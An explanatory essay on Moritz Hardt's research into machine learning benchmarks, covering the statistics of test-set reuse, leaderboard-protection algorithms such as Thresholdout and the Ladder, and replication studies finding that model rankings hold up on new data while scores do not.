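# Moritz Hardt's science of machine learning benchmarks

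## What benchmarks are, what critics say of them, and what Hardt asks

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared task on which researchers publicly compare models. It consists of training data that a model learns from, test data kept out of training, and a metric that scores the model's answers on the test data. Benchmarks have organised much of the field since the late 1980s, and researchers have long tested on the same public data again and again, which statistics textbooks warn against. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who directs the Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, asks why the field made progress anyway. He answers that benchmark rankings tend to hold up on other data, while the scores do not.

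### How a benchmark works

A benchmark starts with a collection of examples for which people have already supplied the correct answers, such as photographs labelled with what they show. The organisers split the collection into a training set and a test set, also called a holdout set. Model builders may use the training set however they like, with any algorithm and any amount of computing power. They then run the finished model on the test set and score it with a metric, such as the share of correct answers. A public leaderboard ranks the models from best to worst.

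The difference between a score and a ranking matters throughout Hardt's argument. MNIST, for example, is a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. *Datasets*, a chapter that Hardt wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan for a textbook on fairness, reproduces its leaderboard from February 1999. A simple linear classifier got 88% of the digits right. A nearest-neighbour method, which uses the labels of the most similar training images, got 95%, and a neural network named LeNet-5 got 99.05%. LeNet-5 therefore ranked first, the nearest-neighbour method second and the linear classifier third. Suppose the three models were tested on new digits from people with worse handwriting, and the linear classifier scored 75%, the nearest-neighbour method 86% and LeNet-5 96%. Every score would be lower, but the ranking would be the same. If the nearest-neighbour method scored 70% instead,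 it would fall below the linear classifier, and the ranking would change too.

The practice developed without a theory. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the first benchmark to Bell Labs in 1959, where Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Highleyman mailed the punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who trained on 40 of the writers, tested on the other 10 and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%. Few people remembered this work by the 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, needed a way to tell whether the speech recognition projects it funded were making progress. Its programme manager Charles Wayne commissioned shared datasets and graded the projects by their performance on them.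 Researchers at first objected to being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour.

The best-known benchmark of the following decades was ImageNet, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in which models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a deep neural network, AlexNet, beat the runner-up by about 11 percentage points, and most of the field turned to deep learning.

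### Hardt's project

According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page describing the department's research at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machine learning researchers have designed and experimented freely since the 1940s on the principle that "anything goes", and the benchmark is the only mechanism that moderates what they do. An idea counts if it beats earlier ideas on the test set, regardless of where it came from. Nobody had worked out why test results should still be reliable after thousands of researchers have tuned their models against the same test set.

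Hardt was publishing research on the reuse of test data by 2015, including a paper with Avrim Blum on reliable leaderboards for machine learning competitions. He and Benjamin Recht later gave datasets a full chapter in their textbook because theoretical courses tended to leave them out. *Datasets* covers much of the same ground, with more on the harms that data collection can do. In 2021 he moderated a panel at the NeurIPS conference, *The Role of Benchmarks in the Scientific Progress of Machine Learning* (Aroyo, Bowman and colleagues), and in 2024 he gave an invited talk at ICLR, another large conference. In the talk's abstract, *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024), he wrote of benchmarks that "there's much we've done with them, but little we know about them". A book manuscript, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), followed online, and Princeton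 University Press published the finished 376-page book on October 6, 2026.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) opens with the mathematics of prediction and the number of test examples needed to tell two models apart. That number grows with the inverse square of the difference between the models, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many examples. Hardt then turns to the reuse of test sets and to the replication crisis in the empirical sciences, where many published findings failed to replicate. In his view, machine learning met the preconditions for such a crisis but largely escaped it, thanks more to the community's norms and habits than to its statistics. The later chapters cover language models, whose training data evaluators do not control and whose abilities human graders increasingly struggle to check.

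Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. His publisher calls benchmarking the engine behind progress in AI. Both descriptions are compatible with Hardt's position, because he accepts nearly all of the critics' objections.

### The critics' case

The broadest objection concerns construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks people treat as measures of general ability resemble a museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired their title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but when the puppet Grover visits, he finds a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and finally a door marked "Everything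 Else" that leads outside. Their two cases are ImageNet, for vision, and GLUE, a set of English sentence tasks, for language understanding.

Critics point to how the contents of benchmarks were chosen. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that other researchers had built for other purposes. More than 100 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest are dog breeds. One analysis traced 45% of the pictures to the United States and about 1% each to China and India. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and cut the list mainly on practical grounds such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting set omits much that a linguist would look for, including the proper handling of negation.

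A finite benchmark could still represent a much larger whole if its examples were drawn at random. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them because there is a list of voters to draw from. There is no such list of the situations that make up "understanding language", so no collection of them, however large, is a random sample of the whole. Raji and colleagues therefore argue that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability. They accept benchmarks for narrow, well-described tasks, of the kind DARPA had in mind, but object to claims of general ability based on a score. Companies readily make such claims. In 2021, Microsoft presented a model's better-than-human result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone towards general AI.

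That step is what the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take apart. They borrow from psychological testing the idea that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test. If M(F) stands for the measured results of a set of models F, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw, then the conclusion needs assumptions A such that M(F) and A together imply I. The wider the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs:

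| Step | What someone concludes | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come at random from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data; results on one metric are informative about others |
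| Conceptualization | It is this good at the task itself, such as classifying images | The problem captures the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success |
| Decision | People should use it for a given purpose | The decision rule reflects what is at stake, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

Applying the scheme to ImageNet reveals several problems. Years of reuse had compromised the independence of models and test data. Scores dropped sharply on similar images from elsewhere, a failure of external validity, the extent to which a result on one dataset holds on others. The metric is also odd. The contest counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses, so for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model earned full marks for guessing that breed plus "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while a model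 that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects from the street scene earned nothing. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about scores. Hardt concludes the same, but their conclusion doesn't independently confirm his, since they rely partly on experiments by him and his co-authors.

In *Compass and certificate*, an essay from a Stanford laboratory, Koyejo argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks keep disagreeing because the same score has two uses. Researchers building a model need a compass to tell them whether a change made it better, and a rough signal is enough for that. Someone outside who must decide whether to trust the model needs a certificate, so the level of the score has to mean something in the setting where people will use the model. In interviews Koyejo cites, academics found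 public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people in product and policy work often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for real decisions. On this reading, both sides are right, because the critics object to benchmarks as certificates and the defenders support them as compasses.

The diagnosis explains a good deal, but it is too easy on the defenders of benchmarks, because Raji and colleagues also object to benchmarks as guides. They recall that chess led AI researchers of the 1960s to concentrate on searching deep trees of moves and neglect other problems and methods. A benchmark can consistently guide research towards a goal that isn't worth reaching, so evidence about the stability of its rankings doesn't answer this objection.

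### What Hardt concedes and what he defends

In an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt lists criticisms of benchmarks. They narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially compared with people. They perpetuate biases about people and cultures. They depend on the labour of annotators who receive little of the profit (about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, according to *Datasets*), and they favour large technology companies. "All of this is true," he writes, but he finds the scientific case for benchmarks much less clear.

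Hardt begins that case with the field's history, arguing that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. This argument is weak on its own, because faster chips and larger datasets might have brought much of the same progress under some other system of evaluation, and there is no second history of the field to compare. Hardt calls it an observation in hindsight, not a scientific lesson. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they followed no scientific principles, and the little theory behind them assumed that researchers would lock the test set away, when in fact they put it on the internet.

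Hardt makes the observation testable by defending model rankings rather than scores. Scores do not carry over even between similar datasets, but in the ImageNet era rankings recurred on new data to a surprising degree, so he holds that they are the main thing benchmarks contribute to science. He does not extend this claim to language models without further work, since unequal preparation for a test can distort their rankings as well as their scores.

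Hardt answers much of the critique by defending only the rankings that benchmarks produce. He can do this without claiming that ImageNet measures "vision", as long as a model that does better on ImageNet also does better on other image problems, which experiments can check. Part of the critique still applies, because which model does better depends on what the test contains. If GLUE barely tests negation, the model at the top of its leaderboard may not be the one that handles negation best.

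Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can use the narrower claim mainly to choose which candidates to try first. *Datasets* describes this as useful, since practitioners can leave the laborious work of comparing types of model to the leaderboard. The same chapter notes that cost, fairness and interpretability also matter, and that nobody understands well how much a new dataset can differ from the benchmark before the ranking stops being a guide. In the 1990s, support vector machines, a rival method, performed about as well as neural networks on digit recognition, which was one reason interest in neural networks declined. Only much later did it emerge that neural networks were clearly superior on benchmarks such as ImageNet.

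Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model for school grades reached 0.19. The contest had a leaderboard and a winner, but a school that relied on the winner to identify struggling pupils would have been wrong about many of them.

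A company can find this out by running a pilot before it commits. Koyejo points out that regulators often cannot, because they either need public evidence before a system reaches users or act after the harm, and because the companies they regulate will optimise against whatever threshold the rule contains. Mistakes also affect different people. A research team that misreads a benchmark loses a training run, but when an unready system passes a test, the people who suffer usually had no say in the testing.

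## The statistical argument that a reused test set should mislead

The objections so far would apply even to an unused test set. There is also a statistical objection to reusing one. A score reliably predicts performance on new data only if the test examples had no influence on the model, and researchers who adjust a model after seeing its score break that condition. They risk test-set overfitting, a gain on the test set that disappears on fresh data from the same source. In 2014 and 2015, Hardt helped prove how badly reuse can go wrong and helped design two ways to make it safer.

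### Models fixed in advance

Suppose that a test set consists of n random examples from some source, and that researchers finished a model before seeing any of them. The model's score is then an average of n independent results, each right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about such averages, the score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

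ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the test scores of all k models lie within ε of their true accuracies. For 10,000 test examples, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.3 percentage points. It would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. Because k appears inside a logarithm, ε grows slowly with the number of models, so by this calculation a whole field could use one test set.

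*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the same bound and states that it holds only if researchers choose all k models independently of the test set. Public leaderboards violate this condition.

### Why the proof fails under adaptive reuse

In adaptive reuse, researchers test repeatedly on one test set and use the results to shape each new model. They keep the changes that raised the score and drop those that lowered it. Suppose a change raises the score by 0.3 points only because the model happened to guess right on a few ambiguous test photographs. The researcher keeps the change and builds on it, so the next model depends partly on those photographs. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover that model, because the model was not chosen independently of the test set.

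The proof works again if we count every model the researcher might have ended up with, depending on the scores. The list of these models is fixed before anyone draws the test set, so the bound applies to all of them. But if each score leads to one of two decisions, 1,000 scores lead to as many as 2^1000 possible final models. Putting that number in place of k raises ε from 2.3 points to about 19. Since ln(2^k) equals k·ln 2, the number of tests is no longer inside a logarithm, and the bound grows in proportion to √(k/n).

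This calculation only gives an upper bound on the error. Showing that reuse can cause an error that large requires an example.

### Voting with random answers

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions with two possible answers each, and coin flips decided which answers are correct. Nobody can predict a coin flip, so every model has a true accuracy of 50%. A contestant submits 1,000 randomly filled answer sheets and receives a score for each. The contestant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.7% becomes 50.3%. A final sheet that gives the most common answer to each question across these 1,000 sheets scores about 60%.

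The gain comes from adding up many small advantages. A random sheet's score typically differs from 50% by about 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point here. After the reversals, every sheet scores at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. On any one question, about 504 of the 1,000 sheets should therefore be right and 496 wrong, a lead of 8 votes for the correct answer. Chance moves that lead up or down by about √1000, or 32 votes, so the correct answer is ahead about 60% of the time.

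For other values of k and n, the average lead is proportional to k/√n and the spread to √k. Their ratio, which determines the final score, is therefore proportional to √(k/n). As long as k is well below n, the final sheet scores about 1/2 + √(k/n)/π.

The 1,000 original sheets all behave as the fixed-model bound predicts, since the contestant wrote them before seeing any score. The best of them should score about 51.6%, which is 1.6 points too high and within the allowed 2.3. Only the last sheet depends on the scores, and its score is wrong by 10 points. The gap between the two widens quickly with the number of submissions:

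| Random sheets submitted | Fixed-model bound (95% confidence) | Best single sheet | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.7 points | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | ±2.0 points | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | ±2.3 points | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | ±2.5 points | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

In Blum and Hardt's version of the attack, the contestant discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. That would yield about 57% in this example, with the same √(k/n) growth. The contestant never has to look at the questions. Rounding the published scores gives little protection, because the attack works whenever the scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or one percentage point here. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, was publishing scores to five decimal places.

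The attack is weaker when there are more than two classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that with m classes the worst-case error grows no faster than the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, up to logarithmic factors. Acharya and Suresh then determined how the worst case depends on m, k and n in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019).

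### The reusable holdout

The safe textbook remedy is to collect a fresh test set whenever a model depends on earlier results, but this is expensive. Another remedy is preregistration, where researchers commit to the whole analysis before they see the data. Hardt thought preregistration was unrealistic, writing in his blog post *The reusable holdout* that "attempts to limit what data scientists will do in practice are ill-fated" (Hardt, 2015).

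He and five colleagues proposed to leave researchers free and put an algorithm between them and the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, published in *Science* in August 2015, named the algorithm Thresholdout. Researchers have full access to the training set. To check a model's accuracy, or any other average between 0 and 1, they send a query to Thresholdout, which proceeds as follows:

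1. It computes the average on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training average. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test average plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a model scores 90% in training and 88% on the test set, its builder would get the reply "90%" and learn only that the gap is small. If the test score were 80%, the reply would be roughly 80%, with enough noise to hide the effect of any single test example.

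The proof relies on differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for releasing statistics about confidential records. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Researchers cannot undo this protection by processing the answers, and it weakens only gradually over a series of questions. It also prevents overfitting, because researchers can't tailor a model to the test examples if the answers barely depend on any one of them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if researchers choose a model through a τ-differentially private algorithm, its score on n test examples is off by τ or more with probability at most 6·exp(−τ²n). For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2·exp(−2τ²n), which is not much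 better.

For Thresholdout as a whole, suppose researchers ask m questions and want every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β. They need a test set on the order of

n ≈ ( ln(m/β) / τ² ) × min( B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) )

where B is the budget. The first factor is what m questions fixed in advance would require anyway, and the second is the price of adaptivity. The number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting to the training set stays below roughly n².

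Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data in which no variable predicted the label. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label set by coin flip. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary test set, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%, because the analyst had used the same test set to pick the variables and to score the classifier. When the analyst accessed the test set through Thresholdout instead, the false gain disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

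The method worked in the experiment, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires, and a different kind of noise. With the proof's constants, answering 10,000 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence would require about eight million test examples, even with a budget of one.

The exponential allowance also helps less than it seems to with large neural networks. These often fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every query uses up budget because the training score exceeds the test score by more than the threshold. The organisers could avoid this by giving Thresholdout a fresh dataset in place of the training set, which the theorem permits, but they would have to collect it.

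### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, solves an easier problem than Thresholdout, because a leaderboard only needs to show the best result so far. The Ladder stores the best score to date and compares each new submission's score with it. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

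Blum and Hardt measure the error of a leaderboard as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published best score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. For the Ladder, with a suitable step, this error is at most on the order of

( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The proof counts possible models, as before. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each published improvement is at least about η, so there can be only about 1/η improvements in the contest. A list of when they happened and what the scores were is enough to reconstruct everything the contestant learned. This list is short even after a million submissions, so the number of models the contestant might have reached stays small enough for the ordinary bound to apply to all of them. A smaller η gives a finer leaderboard but allows more improvements, and balancing these two effects gives the cube root.

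The error bound again grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, but it is still loose at ordinary sizes. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 12 percentage points for 10,000 test examples and 1,000 submissions, and 13 for a million submissions. The guarantee therefore improves on publishing every score mainly in very long contests. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced the error to the order of n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors, by adding noise to the comparison and to the published score. He also found an attack that misleads the original Ladder but not the noisy one.

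For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder without a fixed step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They have no proof for this version, so they tested it. In a simulated voting attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, Kaggle's usual method produced a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from picking the best of k random sheets. They then reran a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Kaggle had used 3,600 test examples for the public leaderboard and kept 8,400 for the final ranking. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

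The rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm when contestants compete honestly. Because this contest had little overfitting, the rerun can't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in real contests.

The Ladder also has difficulty with contestants who hold several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts gain nothing. But both the Ladder and Thresholdout require an organiser who keeps the test labels secret, so neither can protect a benchmark whose labels anyone can download.

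### Why no method can answer everything

The Ladder gives no estimate for a submission that fails to improve on the best, and Thresholdout stops when its budget runs out. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) had already shown that no efficient method can keep answering every question accurately for long. In its setting, an algorithm holds n random examples, and an analyst asks it what share of the population has some property, such as being classified correctly by a certain model. The algorithm can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in n by reporting simple averages if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but if they may depend on earlier answers, no efficient algorithm stays accurate on more than about n³ of them in the worst case.

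The proof constructs an analyst who knows the population but not which n examples the algorithm holds, and who works them out from its answers. Hardt and Ullman borrow a technique used against piracy. A film distributor can put different hidden marks in each customer's copy, so that even if several customers blend their copies, the result still identifies at least one of them. In the proof, the analyst's questions correspond to the marks, and each accurate answer is like a piece of a pirated copy. The analyst needs about n² questions to identify one example, then designs new questions that exclude it and starts again. After nearly n rounds, the algorithm has only a few unidentified examples left, and the analyst can easily find a question that it gets badly wrong. Encryption prevents the algorithm from learning anything about the population from the questions themselves.

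Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit from about n³ to about n². They designed the questions as one continuing sequence, so the analyst didn't have to start over for every example. The new limit is nearly the lowest possible, since an efficient method that adds noise to its answers was already known to handle about n² questions. For a test set of 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million, though the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the exact number.

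Both results assume that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most of cryptography does. They also assume that the data have so many variables that n examples cover only a small part of the possibilities. When the number of variables is very large, on the order of n² in Steinke and Ullman's version, even unlimited computing power doesn't help.

### Possible harm and actual harm

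The proofs show that adaptive reuse can ruin a test set and that no efficient safeguard can prevent this for every possible user, but they don't show that ordinary researchers cause such harm. The contestant with the random answer sheets ignores the task and extracts as much as possible from the scores. The analyst in the hardness proofs already knows the population, so has no need to ask about it. Researchers usually change a model because they expect the change to help on any data of the same kind, and they would have tried many of their ideas regardless of the last score. They may therefore reach far fewer models than the 2^k possible in the worst case.

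Even a well-meaning analyst, however, can get misleading results from a reused test set. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who selected promising variables and then checked the result, as a careful person might, and still overstated the accuracy by 13 points. The harm from reuse therefore depends on what researchers actually do with their scores, and measuring it takes experiments. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

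## Hardt's answer: rankings replicated where scores did not

Kaggle competitions suit the question because the private test examples that decide the final ranking serve as a second, unused test set. Kaggle normally splits the test data at random into these private examples and the public ones used for the leaderboard. If contestants overfitted to the public examples, their private scores should be lower than their public scores.

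Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 34 of these, the score was the share of correct answers. The average gap between the two scores stayed within about two percentage points in all but five of the 34, and the private average was higher about as often as the public one. The five exceptions had obvious flaws, such as a non-random split or a public test set of only 90 examples. The busiest competition received 35,247 submissions without any large effect.

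Some overfitting did occur. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among the top tenth of submissions, but they were small. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the best submissions' public scores were about one point too high.

Roelofs and colleagues left out changes in rank because chance alone can reshuffle hundreds of nearly tied contestants, so their study supports Hardt's claim about rankings only indirectly. Contestants also knew that hidden data would decide the winner, which gave them a reason not to tune too closely to the public scores. ImageNet researchers had no such deterrent and reused the same images for about a decade.

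### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

No one had set aside a second test set for ImageNet, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made one for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from the same period as the originals, gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions as before, and kept 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, they took 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals. Then they ran existing models on both new sets.

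Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
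| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

With 10,000 images, each new score is uncertain by about one point in either direction, so the changes at the top mean little.

A lower score could come from overfitting or from harder images. To tell the two apart, Recht and colleagues compared weaker models with stronger ones. The stronger models were mostly newer, and their builders had had more chances to adapt to the test set. If part of their advantage came from overfitting, that part should disappear on new images, and a one-point lead on the old test should shrink to less than a point on the new one. On ImageNet, however, the relation was roughly

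new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Two models that scored 60% and 80% on the old images would score about 46.4% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 22.2. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69.

A slope above one is strong evidence against severe overfitting, but it doesn't exclude milder forms. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all scores by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Harder images can also steepen the line on their own. If they doubled every model's errors, for example, the slope would be 2, and moderate overfitting could lower it to 1.69 undetected.

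The size of the ImageNet drop depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues had chosen the new images. They had tried to match the old and new pictures by the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed its class, but their estimates of this share were noisy because they came from about ten workers per picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this noise biased the comparison. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the unclear pictures, while the new Flickr candidates still included many. When an old and a new picture both got eight votes out of ten, the new one was therefore more likely to have scored above its true share by chance.

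Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of workers accepted the old pictures and 80.7% the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated the drop in accuracy at 3.6 points (±1.5) instead of 11.7. The slope, which they calculated as 1.13 before the correction, fell to 1.01 (±0.09). Progress on the old images still carried over almost fully to the new ones, but the slope is no longer clearly above one, and the result is consistent with slight overfitting.

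The correction weakens the claim that scores don't replicate, because most of the drop came from a flaw in the replication. It also illustrates why Hardt prefers rankings, since a subtle error in choosing pictures moved the scores by about eight points but left the order almost intact. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt trace another large drop to how pictures were chosen. They collected images for ImageNet's categories by searching web captions, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on these images. ImageNet's workers had looked at each picture before accepting it, which favoured stereotypical views of each object.

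Copying ImageNet's procedure also copies its faults. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) kept the old test images but asked people to mark every label that fitted, since many photographs show several objects and ImageNet names only one. A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, and 0.51 among the stronger half.

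Some of the missing progress came from models guessing which of several objects ImageNet had labelled. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. The training labels have the same bias, and so would any new test set made in the same way, so this is not test-set overfitting and the replication by Recht and colleagues could not have detected it. The relation between old and corrected scores was still close to a straight line within each half, so the ranking largely survived, but a one-point lead among the best models meant less than it used to.

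### Changing the dataset altogether

Both replications tested models on pictures much like those they had trained on. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have preferred the same models if the field had developed around a very different dataset. They built one with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures per category, as in ImageNet, but excluded ImageNet's categories. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. A language model matched captions to dictionary definitions of the categories, and nobody checked the resulting labels.

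Salaudeen and Hardt first compared six neural network designs, or architectures, and later extended the comparison to nine, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022. They trained each one from scratch on the new pictures. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order. The best architecture was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative gains across all nine had a correlation of 0.99 between the two.

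Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect, so they could have kept tuning an underperforming model until it reached its expected rank. They guarded against this by fixing the number of tuning runs per model in advance and widening the search only if some model failed to train at all.

Nine architectures are still a small sample, and these nine were milestones spread over a decade, so they differed much more than the models in most leaderboard disputes. Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures three times each on CIFAR-10, and the results of several of the best ones overlapped. They had also picked architectures that were popular in public software libraries. An architecture becomes popular partly because it works on other people's data, so these nine were probably more likely to keep their order than nine random ImageNet entries.

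The results are less favourable on images collected for a practical purpose. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on six such datasets. Among networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, ten more points on ImageNet went with 2.9 more points on microscope images of proteins and 1.1 more on wildlife camera photographs. The gain was half a point or less on skin cancer, cassava leaf disease, diabetic eye disease and satellite images.

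The satellite images are a weak test of rankings, because nearly every network classified more than 98.5% of them correctly. On eye disease, where there was still room to improve, changes to the training mattered more than the choice of architecture. The winning Kaggle entry scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. Fang and colleagues used larger images, extra data and more varied training pictures, and got 0.896 from a 50-layer ResNet and 0.890 from a 152-layer one, although the larger network is better on ImageNet.

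Hardt's claim in his essay on benchmarks that "The better a model is on ImageNet, the better it is elsewhere, too" is too broad. Earlier research had found a close relation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on 12 other datasets, but Fang and colleagues point out that all 12 came from the web. ImageNot also came from the web. They also cite a 2021 study in which Tuggener and colleagues trained 500 architectures from scratch on a more varied set of datasets and found that accuracy there correlated only weakly with ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet's ranking separates AlexNet from its successors on most image problems but is a poor guide to choosing among good networks for specialised images.

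### Why reuse did so little harm

Part of the explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer the same n test questions. For each question, write +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the difference between the two scores. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and Δ is the true difference in accuracy, each number has variance d − Δ². For closely matched models this is almost d, so the standard error of the comparison is about

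√( d / n )

With d = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points. Two models that were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently would have d = 0.375 and a standard error of 0.61 points. Mistakes that both models make cancel out when their scores are compared, as does any inflation that affects both scores equally, so a ranking can be more reliable than the scores it is based on.

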